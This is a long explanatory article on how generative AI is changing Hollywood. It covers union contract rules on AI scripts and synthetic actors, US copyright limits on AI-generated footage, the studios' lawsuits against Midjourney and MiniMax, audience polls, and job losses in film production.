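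If an executive dislikes a scene and sends the film's writer a new version made by a chatbot, the executive has to disclose that AI wrote it. The writer can ignore the AI version or work from it, and keeps the same credit and pay either way, because AI text does not count as another writer's work. If the executive instead has a chatbot write a whole first script and hires someone to fix it, that person counts as the first writer and gets a first writer's pay and credit. These rules remove much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft. But the executive can still ask a chatbot to criticize the scene and pass the criticism on as notes, which studios have always sent to writers.

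A replica of a dead actor, such as Val Kilmer's in *As Deep as the Grave*, would normally count as independently created. Under SAG-AFTRA's contract, the studio needs consent from the actor's estate. Since July it also has to pay at least the minimum for a day's acting, which was $1,246 before this year's 3% rise:

$1,246 × 1.03 ≈ $1,283

The estate also receives residuals, the payments actors get when a film is shown again or sold to another outlet, if a living actor would have earned them for the same performance. It is unclear how the daily minimum would apply to a part with more than an hour of screen time. The estate of a famous actor can ask for far more than the minimum, so it will matter most for minor actors, whose families have little bargaining power and may not know what a replica is worth.

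Generated backgrounds raise the fewest contractual problems. Erwin used AI to turn cardboard boxes into carved palace columns, which involved no actor's likeness and no writing. The director has to be part of the decision, but this was not an obstacle for Erwin. IATSE's contract protects crew members from having to write prompts that would cost a colleague their job, but it does not require the studio to build physical sets. Much digital scenery comes from effects companies without a union contract, and Doug Liman's *Bitcoin* was filmed on a grey stage in London, where Hollywood's crew agreements generally don't apply.

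AI could also save the most money by replacing sets and locations. The contracts are strictest about writing and acting, where the studios have shown much less use of AI so far. The rules may be part of the reason, but sets are also easier to generate than convincing performances.

### How the guilds find and punish a breach

A writer may be able to tell from a strange draft that an executive used a chatbot, but nobody can tell from a finished film whether AI was used to extend a wall of the set. The guilds therefore depend on what studios disclose and what members report. The WGA can request a meeting with each company at least twice a year about its use of AI, subject to confidentiality agreements. It also keeps its right under federal labour law to demand information it needs to enforce the AI rules. Studios' briefings to SAG-AFTRA are confidential too. Confidentiality probably makes studios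 more candid, but ordinary members can't easily check what their union has been told.

Some of the duties are weaker than they first appear. For example, a studio now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask an actor for a scan, but it does not have to volunteer the reason. An extra has to ask for it, which takes some courage on the first morning of a job.

If a guild suspects a breach, it can file a grievance, which is a detailed formal complaint. If the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator they have agreed on makes a binding decision. The WGA's contract lists its possible arbitrators. The process is mostly private, so a studio can settle a complaint without the public learning of it. There appears to be no published ruling on the AI clauses of the film and television contracts.

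The 2026 actors' contract lets the union seek damages beyond what a human would have earned in the role if a studio breaks the rules on synthetics. If damages were limited to those earnings, a studio that saved $500,000 by replacing an actor who would have cost $50,000 could pay the $50,000 and still come out $450,000 ahead. The contract sets no figure for the additional damages, so the strength of the deterrent depends on what an arbitrator awards.

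The best-known dispute over AI acting so far involves a video game. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, who originated the voice, had agreed to its use. The union complained that the company had not notified it and bargained before replacing work that living actors could have done. Games have a separate contract, but a film studio could face the same complaint, since an estate can consent only for the dead actor.

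### Should the guilds have refused?

Some of the guilds' critics think these rules concede too much. Justine Bateman, an actor and director who advised SAG-AFTRA on AI during the 2023 negotiations, objected to the resulting contract mentioning synthetic performers at all. She compared this to a union approving the use of non-union actors. In her view, a union that sets terms for replacing its members has already accepted that they can be replaced. She has since founded Credo 23, which certifies films made without generative AI and runs a festival for them.

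The 2026 contract did not end this argument. Welk writes in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors regard anything short of a complete ban as a failure. RedShark News (2026) reports that other critics inside the union think "significant additional value" is too vague to hold up when studios test it. They also dislike the four-year term because, if studios start using synthetics in 2027, the union can bargain and go to arbitration but cannot strike over the issue until 2030.

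Crabtree-Ireland has long argued that unions fail when they try to block a technology and do better when they shape how employers use it. He concedes the new rules are not quite a prohibition, but calls them "a very strong disincentive" in The News' *Hollywood studios and actors union find common ground on AI*. The union also had to find terms the studios would sign. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that studios have always resisted contract language on technology they have not yet used, and this reluctance helped cause the 2023 strike.

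I find it hard to fault the union on synthetic performers alone.

A contract that didn't mention them would not have banned them. The union would have had to argue each case under general labour law, with no agreed test and no special damages. A ban would probably have required a longer strike, after members had already gone 118 days without studio work. Bateman's objection is stronger when applied to AI as a whole. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, treats the contracts as rules for governing AI's use, and the directors' new training programme is designed for members who will work with it.

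A ban on synthetic actors would also not have protected the carpenters and painters whose sets AI can replace. Their union's contract is the next to expire, in July 2027, so they will bargain with the studios three years before the actors, writers and directors can strike again.

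## Who owns AI footage, and who may train on films?

When carpenters and painters build a palace set, the studio owns whatever is original in the design, but when software generates the palace from a written prompt, American law may give nobody any copyright in it. The software's developer may also have trained it on another studio's films without permission. Both problems matter more to a studio than to a hobbyist, because a studio makes its money by selling exclusive rights.

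### Why a prompt does not make an author

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office took the position that copyright covers AI output only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Writing prompts is not enough, but people can earn protection by contributing their own work that remains recognisable in the result, or by creatively arranging or changing the output. Most commenters on the subject agreed that wholly AI-generated material should have no copyright, according to the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

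The US Copyright Office tested a prompt for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, its expression or any clothes under the robe, so the software filled in those details. It also added an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office took this as proof that prompts give users too little control. Revising a prompt many times doesn't secure copyright either, because American copyright depends on originality rather than effort.

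A cinematographer is a human author whose rights the studio acquires by contract, while software has no rights to transfer. This difference remains even if, as film-makers might object, directors also work by describing what they want and choosing the best take.

The Office's rule gives artists a legal reason to prompt with more than text. If an artist draws a creature and a video model animates the drawing, the studio can claim copyright in whatever parts of the drawing remain visible. The rule suits Eyeline and Jon Erwin, who already start from filmed actors or partly built sets.

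In the main court case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in an image made by his "Creativity Machine", as Bomboy (2026) describes in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The Supreme Court could still decide later whether a work with no human author can be copyrighted, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out. Because Thaler named the machine as the author, the courts didn't have to decide how much human work would have been enough, which film studios need to know.

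### What a studio has to declare

A studio has to register an American film with the U.S. Copyright Office before it can sue for copying. The Office's March 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, briefly explain what people contributed, and leave the AI material out of their claim. Applicants who knowingly give false information can lose the registration.

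Routine AI assistance is much less of a copyright problem. Reed Smith, a law firm, lists colour correction and de-blurring as film work that doesn't affect copyright, and HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) treats de-ageing an actor the same way. The hard cases lie between those jobs and full generation. A film may have 2,000 effects shots from several companies, and the studio may not know which of them contain an AI-generated patch of wall. ETCentric's *Copyright Office Says AI ‘Assisted’ Content Can Be Protected* quotes a complaint, apparently about requirements to disclose such material, that they would be "burdensome and unworkable" for films and television. The same article calls the Office's report a good result for the studios overall, because a larger human work can include AI elements without losing its copyright.

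### Why backgrounds are safer than characters

The Copyright Office said, for example, that a film with AI-generated effects or background art can be copyrighted even if those elements cannot be copyrighted separately (George and Bjorklund, *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, 2025).

In *Moses*, Ben Kingsley acts in front of generated scenery. Anyone who copied the scene would copy his filmed performance, the dialogue, the framing and the editing, so the studio could sue. Someone who copied only the generated scenery might not be liable, but few people would want to buy it on its own.

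A studio can use a popular character in sequels, toys and theme parks for decades. Suppose a studio generated a purple dragon from prompts alone and the film was a hit. Copyright would still cover the script and the film as a whole, but a toy company might be free to sell an identical dragon. The studio could try to rely on trademark law, or on any parts of the design that an artist had drawn or changed.

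| On screen | What people contributed | Can an American studio own it? |
|---|---|---|
| A filmed actor made to look younger | The performance and camerawork | Yes, since the AI assists human work |
| Actors in front of a generated background | The acting, script, lighting and editing | The scene, yes; the background alone, probably not |
| A creature generated from an artist's drawing | The drawing | Whatever remains visible of the drawing |
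| A character generated from prompts | The prompts, and perhaps a script | The script, yes; the character's appearance, probably not |

Tilly Norwood's creators could have trouble claiming copyright in her appearance in America. The number of versions they tried would not count towards a claim, and they would need to show that people had creatively designed or altered how she looks. Netflix's guidance requires partners on its productions to get written approval before they use AI to generate a main character or a setting central to the story.

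### The suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

A developer has to copy material to train a model on it. American law sometimes allows unlicensed copying as "fair use". *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) explains that courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. Some courts have accepted training as fair use, either because they found it transformative or because the copyright owners failed to prove harm to their market.

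The studios have therefore focused more on what the models produce. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) contrasts their suits with earlier ones about language models, which mostly concerned training. A judge can easily compare a generated picture of Darth Vader with a frame from *Star Wars*, whereas evidence about training is usually on the developer's computers.

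Disney and Universal sued the AI image company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it in September. The court combined the cases. The studios object to Midjourney training on their work and to its users generating pictures of characters such as Yoda, Superman and Bart Simpson. Midjourney argues that its training is fair use.

The studios' lawyers should soon know much more about that training. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that both sides had agreed to. Midjourney must copy all the data behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The copy must include the captions, which could show whether the training data named the studios' characters. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the lawyers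 can question that person under oath.

Midjourney is trying to remove the studios' claim of contributory infringement. Direct infringement means copying something yourself, while contributory infringement means being responsible for someone else's copying. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited contributory liability in a case about Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Midjourney argues that the ruling defeats the studios' contributory claim because there is no evidence that it encouraged users to infringe, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on the question by mid-October, and the direct infringement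 claims would remain even if Midjourney won.

The same three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs the video generator Hailuo AI, in September 2025. MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the company promoted Hailuo with pictures and videos of the studios' characters, and paid Instagram users to do the same. It also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, according to the law firm Offit Kurman.

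On 22 May 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax. The company had argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over it, but its application for an American trademark was enough to overcome that objection at this stage. The judge also found the studios' claims about training and output plausible, and treated MiniMax's advertising as grounds for the contributory infringement claim. This makes MiniMax an easier target than Midjourney after the Cox decision. The studios still have to prove their case, and collecting damages from a company based in Shanghai could be difficult.

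Neither suit has produced a decision on whether training on films is fair use, and courts may first decide in other cases whether training on copyrighted work in general is. In the suits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI, both sides want the judge to rule without a trial. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that Midjourney and Runway asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI, while some AI start-ups sided with the authors and publishers. Illustrators who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and Runway will wait longer, because the judge has moved their key hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

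YouTube creators have also sued AI video companies, accusing them of getting round YouTube's technical protections to collect training clips. If the courts treat that as a separate offence, a developer could lose even if training itself is fair use. Judges have allowed such suits against ByteDance and Runway to continue (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*; Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). Runway's case affects studios directly, because some of them use its tools.

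### Seedance 2.0

In February 2026 a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a Los Angeles rooftop, made with ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, spread widely online. The Economist reported that Disney, Paramount and the Motion Picture Association were among those who sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyright. ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and added safeguards to the tool.

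The clip was an odd symbol for a copyright dispute, because studios don't own actors' faces, which separate likeness laws cover, and a scene of two men fighting on a roof need not copy any particular film. The studios' stronger complaints concern recognisable characters and the films that ByteDance may have used for training.

Safeguards such as filters can block a prompt that names Spider-Man or check a finished clip for his costume, but they don't remove anything the model has already learned in training. The letters also didn't stop ByteDance's work on video models. It has since released a more powerful version, Seedance 2.5.

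### Disney, Lionsgate and the trouble with licensing

Disney tried licensing its characters as well as suing. In December 2025 it agreed to a three-year licence that would let users of OpenAI's Sora generate short videos with more than 200 Disney characters, but not with actors' faces or voices. The licence was mainly for fans' clips rather than for making Disney's own films. Disney also planned to invest $1bn in OpenAI as part of the deal.

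Disney's licensing deal with OpenAI collapsed in March 2026 when OpenAI shut Sora down, so it is little help in estimating what such a licence is worth, but it may still help Disney in court. One test of fair use is whether the copying harms a market for the original, including the market for licences. If AI companies will pay to use Mickey Mouse, Disney can argue that those who don't pay are depriving it of income. Midjourney could reply that a deal that lasted three months is weak evidence of a market.

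Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, tried a different kind of licence in September 2024. It gave Runway access to its library of more than 20,000 titles to build a model for Lionsgate's own use. The studio's vice-chairman, Michael Burns, expected the model to save "millions and millions of dollars".

A year later, TheWrap reported that the project had run into trouble. One unnamed person familiar with it said the library was too small to create a model, and that even Disney's would be. Lionsgate said it was happy with the progress of its AI work. The library sounds enormous, but a rough calculation makes the complaint believable. If the titles averaged an hour each, they would yield this many five-second clips:

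20,000 × 3,600 ÷ 5 = 14.4 million

Alibaba trained Wan on billions of images and videos. Netflix's researchers needed only 4 million videos to teach an existing model to follow movement, so Lionsgate has plenty of material for fine-tuning. But the model a studio fine-tunes has usually been trained on other people's work, so fine-tuning it only on the studio's own films doesn't settle the legal question.

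A studio that owns its film library still needs actors' consent to use their faces in new scenes, and the guilds still demand a share of licensing money.

At a conference in May, the producer Lori McCreary suggested licensing smaller things, such as the way a character moves, for a monthly or yearly fee. That could suit fine-tuning better than selling an entire library once.

### Licensed models and a log of prompts

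A production that wants to avoid the training dispute can choose a model whose developer had permission to use its training data. Moonvalley, a Canadian-founded AI company, said it had trained its video model Marey only on licensed footage. InterPositive filmed its own training material, though it may also have started from an existing model. Users generally have to trust such statements, because developers seldom publish a full list of their training data.

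Using licensed films solves the problem of permission to train a model, but it doesn't make a character generated from prompts ownable.

Native Foreign, the company working with Vertigo on *Critterz*, records every prompt it uses. Its chief creative officer, Nik Kleverov, told the same conference that the aim was to ensure that no prompt referred to an established title, Screen Daily reported.

The log could be useful if someone accused the company of copying a character on purpose. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with a usual maximum of $30,000. But unintentional copying can still be infringement, and even a prompt that doesn't ask for protected material can produce it, so someone has to check the pictures as well as the prompts. In the MiniMax case, the studios allege that Hailuo's output often contained costumes and other details that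 the prompt had not mentioned.

A log may also help a company's opponent in a lawsuit. Midjourney has asked the court for every prompt the studios entered into its software, and a company that keeps complete records has more to hand over. Drawings and edited versions would be more useful to keep for copyright registration, since prompts alone don't establish authorship.

McCreary wants contracts to cover AI tools that people may not notice they are using. She said so much ordinary software now contains AI that contracts should cover how a writer used it, as well as whether they did.

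### Do the studios do what they sue over?

Midjourney accuses the studios of hypocrisy. In a filing of 29 June 2026, it argued that if they train models on other people's work, this would be "powerful evidence" that the industry considers such training fair use. It also raised the defence of "unclean hands", which asks a court to deny relief to a party that has itself behaved badly.

A magistrate judge ordered the studios on 15 June to produce some data about their AI use but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Atkins (2026) in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* says that the order covered limited material on market harm, technical safeguards and the remedies the studios seek. In practice, it left out AI that consumers don't see. Midjourney also wants records of that AI, including any from models that studios built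 for storyboards or ideas, according to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*.

The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the request a "fishing expedition". He said the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and programmes, and that they aren't trying to stop AI or even close its business.

That is a fair answer to part of the charge, because using AI to extend a set is different from selling pictures of someone else's characters. Disney can object to unlicensed images of Darth Vader and hire people to develop its own effects software without contradicting itself.

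The charge is harder to answer on training. Many of the best video generators were probably trained on films and online videos whose owners never agreed. If Disney says that such training is unlawful, its agreement with OpenAI looks awkward, unless Disney was satisfied with how Sora had been trained. There is still no public proof that any of the three plaintiffs, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., trained a model on other people's work without permission. The companies that have said most about using generative AI in their productions are Netflix and Amazon, which are not suing in either case.

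Judge Kronstadt seems to take Midjourney's request seriously. At a hearing on 17 August, he questioned the limits on that request and suggested that the studios' own use of copyrighted works could matter to fair use and to the market for licences, according to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026).

A legal victory on training could also cause trouble for studios that rely on outside tools, because the same reasoning might apply to the models behind those tools. A ruling that covered only the output would suit the studios better, because it would protect Yoda and Superman while leaving film-makers free to keep generating crowds and palace walls with the same software.

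## Do audiences object?

Even if the courts let studios generate crowds and palace walls with AI, viewers could refuse to watch the films. In polls, most people accept AI for effects and translation but not in place of actors. Their actual viewing choices are harder to measure, because few films advertise their use of AI, and those that do differ from other films in many other ways.

### What viewers tell pollsters

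The most detailed public poll is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025). On 2–5 October 2025 YouGov asked 1,106 American adults whether it was acceptable "for filmmakers to use artificial intelligence (AI)" in 15 different ways. The margin of error was four percentage points. These are the answers for eight of the uses:

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
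| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% |
| De-ageing an actor | 38% | 40% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Recreating dead actors | 18% | 59% |
| Playing a role that would normally go to a human | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% |

The poll came within weeks of the row over Tilly Norwood, which may have hardened opinions about AI performers. But Gallup found a similar divide in a survey about advertising. People accepted AI as a creative tool and were less comfortable when it replaced human images and voices.

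The wording of the questions also affects the answers. A third of YouGov's respondents accepted a film whose pictures and sound all come from AI, even though it would have no actors on camera. At least 22% of respondents therefore accepted such a film but not replacing all the actors, perhaps because the first question mentions a human writer and the second mentions people losing their parts.

Britons gave similar answers when YouGov polled 2,002 of them on 27–28 February 2025, during the Oscars argument over *The Brutalist*. In that poll, 48% thought it acceptable for film-makers to use AI, and 39% did not. Yet 78% accepted it for special effects such as lighting, so at least 30% accepted this common use without approving of AI in films generally. Only 29% accepted small changes to an actor's vocal performance, like those in *The Brutalist*, and 23% accepted bringing back dead or unavailable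 actors. In an iHeartMedia study cited by Hannan, which covered media more broadly, 75% of respondents didn't want AI in their media.

Older Americans are more tolerant than younger ones of AI as a tool. In the October poll, 74% of people aged 65 or over accepted AI effects, against 49% of those under 30. These figures have a margin of error of about eight or nine points because each group had only a few hundred people. But 53% of the oldest group and 59% of the youngest told YouGov that an AI-generated character would make them less interested in a live-action film.

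Teenagers may object less than adults. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) measured net interest, the share of people AI makes more interested minus the share it makes less interested. Net interest was positive among Americans aged 13 to 17 for every type of media, and most negative among those over 55. For films and series with AI scripts, the gap between teenagers and people aged 18 to 24 was 58 points. Luminate's summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable this large gap is.

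Other surveys of young people are less encouraging for the studios. In October, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Young audiences favor new actors over influencers in UCLA survey* that only 41.3% of about 1,500 Americans aged 10 to 24 thought AI could tell a story, compared with 70.2% for films. In November, the research firm NRG found that nearly two-thirds of Generation Z thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, according to Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*. Yet 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a larger share than in older generations.

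An earlier NRG study from the first months of 2026, done with TheWrap, asked people about their own viewing. TheWrap reports that 56% thought AI actors would never be as good as human ones. But for most kinds of content, the largest group said AI would make no difference to their interest.

### The same work with two labels

To find out how much the idea of AI affects people's enjoyment, researchers can show the same work to randomly chosen groups under different labels:

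label effect = average rating when labelled human-made − average rating when labelled AI-made

Hume writes that studies across several art forms have found that people prefer work they believe a human made. The work being compared is identical, so a reliable difference must come from the label. A 2026 study by researchers at Stanford University and Reed College found that people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a human had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*.

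These results suggest that people don't judge only what they see and hear. Some listeners may have objected on principle, but others may have paid less attention because they expected a machine's song to be dull. Researchers could test this by asking people what they think of AI art before they listen. If only the opponents of AI art engaged less, principle would be the more likely explanation.

A song is also a poor stand-in for a film, because an AI label on a song may cover everything the listener hears, while a film could get the same label even if only the wall behind Ben Kingsley were AI-generated.

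### Three versions of early America

By coincidence, three of the best-known AI productions of 2026 are about George Washington's America, and the public has reacted to them very differently.

*On This Day... 1776* is a series of three- to five-minute episodes from Darren Aronofsky's studio Primordial Soup, shown on Time's YouTube channel. Its images are entirely AI-generated, according to heise online's *AI Slop*. PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026) reports that human actors provide the voices, and that people edit the episodes and correct the colour.

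The first episodes of Darren Aronofsky's AI series *On This Day … 1776* came out in late January and were badly received. Dark Horizons' *Aronofsky’s AI Series “1776” Draws Backlash* reported 404 likes and 9,994 dislikes for the trailer, about 25 dislikes for every like. YouTube stopped showing dislikes to the public in 2021, so the dislike count may be an estimate, and some of the people who clicked had probably come because of the controversy. But professional critics were hostile too. The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky’s On This Day … 1776* described the series as suited to a viewer "with radically lowered expectations".

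Jon Erwin's *Young Washington* also drew complaints about AI before its release, according to *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (Tan, 2026). The film still took $19.4m in its opening weekend in America and Canada, against a forecast of about $15m, and went on to gross $47m on a $20m production budget. Critics were lukewarm, with 59% of reviews on Rotten Tomatoes positive, but opening audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it an A. Bibbiani's main complaint in *‘Young Washington’ Review* (2026) was about the distributor's appeal for money at the end.

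Takings then fell by about two-thirds in the second weekend, to $6.4m, according to Fortune (2026). That is a steep drop for a film that its audience liked, but much of it is probably because the film opened on the weekend of America's 250th birthday. The distributor, Angel Studios, also sells many tickets in advance, and had sold 109,000 at one point before the release, Movieguide's *Angel CEO Hopes Audiences Are ‘Moved by the Experience’ of New Movie* reports.

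The third production, Netflix's *The American Experiment*, appears to have no public viewing figure. Even a large audience would be weak evidence that viewers don't object, because subscribers pay nothing extra to watch it and may not know about the AI. Data on whether they stopped watching during the AI-generated battles would be more useful.

| | *On This Day... 1776* | *Young Washington* | *The American Experiment* |
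|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the viewer | Free | A cinema ticket | Included in a subscription |
| Amount of AI | Every image | About 100 shots | 17 minutes in five episodes |
| Known reaction | About 25 dislikes for every like on the trailer | A $19.4m opening and an A from audiences | No public figure |

Comparing *1776* with *Young Washington* can't establish that viewers hate full generation but tolerate a little AI around real actors, though polls suggest they do. Viewers might have disliked *1776* just as much if Aronofsky had filmed the same scripts with stiff actors. *Young Washington* had Ben Kingsley, a patriotic holiday and a distributor with loyal customers, all of which may have helped it. The people who most dislike AI may also have stayed at home, in which case CinemaScore didn't poll them. The forecast also doesn't show what the film would have earned without AI, since the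 row could have reduced its ticket sales or brought it free publicity.

### Do viewers not care, or not know?

Supporters of AI can argue that people don't mind how a film was made if it is good. Most Americans surveyed by YouGov accept AI effects, and audiences enjoyed *Young Washington* even though its director had talked openly about using AI.

Another explanation is that viewers don't object because nobody tells them AI was used. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, says the most common uses in mainstream films are usually invisible to audiences. Hannan notes that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's AI to cut figures out of shots in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and largely escaped criticism. The research firm Hub found that 72% of viewers wanted companies always to disclose AI use and another 21% wanted disclosure if AI played a major role, Advanced Television reports.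 However, it is easy to tell a pollster you want disclosure, and few of those viewers may ever read a notice.

Recent disputes offer some support for both explanations. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old who saw Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August, found an animated segment "really off-putting" and guessed that it was AI. He was reacting to how it looked, but the wider anger on social media grew when Roth admitted using AI. An early reviewer of *Stop! That! Train!* thought some shots looked generated and noticed a credit for the AI effects company Acme, and that suspicion was enough for others to call for a boycott. The director replied that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI".

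Both explanations can be true of the same person, who enjoys a scene and then feels cheated on learning how it was made. They also probably apply to different uses of AI. Few people would mind that AI had removed a microphone from a shot, but many might object if a character they had cried over turned out to be synthetic.

A streaming service could largely answer this question by showing a notice such as "AI generated the battle scenes" to a random half of the people who select a series. Suppose 70% of the viewers who don't see the notice finish the series. If 69% of those who see it also finish, viewers don't much care about the AI. If only 50% do, the series was keeping some of its audience only because they didn't know about the AI. Netflix could run this test more easily than any university, though it would have little reason to publish a bad result.

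Researchers outside the company could look for natural experiments. Apple Music and Spotify have begun flagging AI tracks, so researchers could compare listening before and after a label appears. Europe's disclosure rules might allow a similar comparison with America, if the notices are prominent enough for people to notice. To measure quality as well, researchers would need versions of the same film with and without AI. Steven Soderbergh may have both, because the original version of his John Lennon documentary didn't include the generated images, according to Фильм Про.

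*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a dystopian film by Zack London in which AI made every image, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (CBS News, 2026) calls it the first major cinema release of its kind. The first reactions were mixed, according to *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026). A wider release follows in late January. Strong ticket sales would show that a large audience will knowingly pay for a fully generated film. A flop would be harder to interpret, because many independent science-fiction films made without AI also fail.

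### Micro-dramas and the flood of cheap video

Even viewers who dislike AI films may see many of them, because software that cuts the cost of battle scenes also makes bad video almost free to produce. The Economist's cautionary example is Chinese micro-dramas, phone serials that are often "crassly titillating" and increasingly made with AI. The television producer Evan Shapiro dismissed such material as "bullshit" and said it poses little danger to Hollywood because viewers will continue to appreciate high-quality work.

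Some evidence supports Shapiro. In the survey of 10- to 24-year-olds, going to a new film at the cinema was the most popular weekend activity for the third year running. In music, the streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but said in October that they made up only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also keeps them out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience. In Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood*, Tess Dinerstein, who acts in dramas made for phones, says she doubts that such dramas will ever be entirely AI, because her fans "want to see what I'm up to".

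However, cheap AI video can attract viewers. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a two-hour video about medieval peasants with 2.3 million views. It competes with history videos that somebody researched, though hardly with *The Odyssey*, since it was meant to help people fall asleep. Large audiences also don't necessarily approve of what they watch. An AI trailer for an imaginary live-action *Princess Mononoke* got 22 million views, and its maker received death threats.

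People can appreciate good films and still spend the evening on something else, which weakens Shapiro's reply. His figures on YouTube viewing suggest that many already do. A micro-drama can take ten minutes of viewing time from a film without being better than it, and AI lets micro-drama producers make many more episodes for the same money.

The Economist suggests AI may help studios compete with micro-dramas and online video, but a polished look may be worth less once everyone can afford it. Antioch Hwang, who designs YouTube thumbnails, told Understanding AI that top creators have started using rougher-looking ones to stand out.

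## Has AI cost film workers their jobs?

In May 2026 Hannan said that Los Angeles County had lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs had fallen by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. Both figures match official data, but they describe different places, and most of the losses came too early for video generators to have caused them.

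### Where the figures come from

The 35% figure covers the whole United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), employment in film and video production fell 36%, from 289,100 people in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026. These dates make the fall look especially large, because October 2022 was the peak of a hiring boom and the February figure was preliminary and 15,000 lower than January's. From February 2020, just before the pandemic, to January 2026, employment fell 18%.

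Los Angeles had an average of 149,900 film and sound-recording jobs in 2022 and 109,600 in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*. This 27% fall may be the source of the phrase "more than a quarter". The average fell again to 101,100 in 2025, about a third below 2022. Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, cites a county study that puts the loss at 36%, with 92,454 jobs left in 2025. That was 21% below the 2019 level, so Los Angeles has lost much more than the jobs it gained in the boom.

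National employment seems to have stopped falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, which also counts cinemas and music, shows 324,600 jobs in August 2026. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports 331,700 in November. Unemployment among people who last worked in these industries jumped from 10.7% in September to 19.3% in October, but that rate comes from a household survey, and such a large one-month change may be mostly noise.

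### Most of the fall came before the video models

The Bureau's monthly figures show when the production jobs disappeared:

| Month | Production jobs | Share of the fall to February 2026 | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | – | The peak |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | 54% | ChatGPT was less than two months old |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | 82% | The actors were on strike |
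| February 2024 | 232,800 | 54% | Both strikes were over |
| January 2025 | 196,600 | 89% | *The Eternaut* was not yet out |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | 100% | Preliminary figure |

More than half of the fall in jobs had happened by January 2023, over three months before the writers went on strike. Neither the strikes nor AI can explain that part. The Bureau doesn't explain the drop of 35,700 jobs between December and January, but a change in how it classifies companies might account for some of it. If so, the real fall since 2022 was smaller than 36%.

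By January 2025, before Netflix first showed viewers a generated effects shot, 89% of the fall in jobs had already happened, so it is very hard to blame generative video for most of the slump. Image generators and chatbots arrived earlier than good video models and could have taken work from some artists and writers before January 2025. AI may also have stopped jobs from coming back after the strikes, but job counts can't measure that effect.

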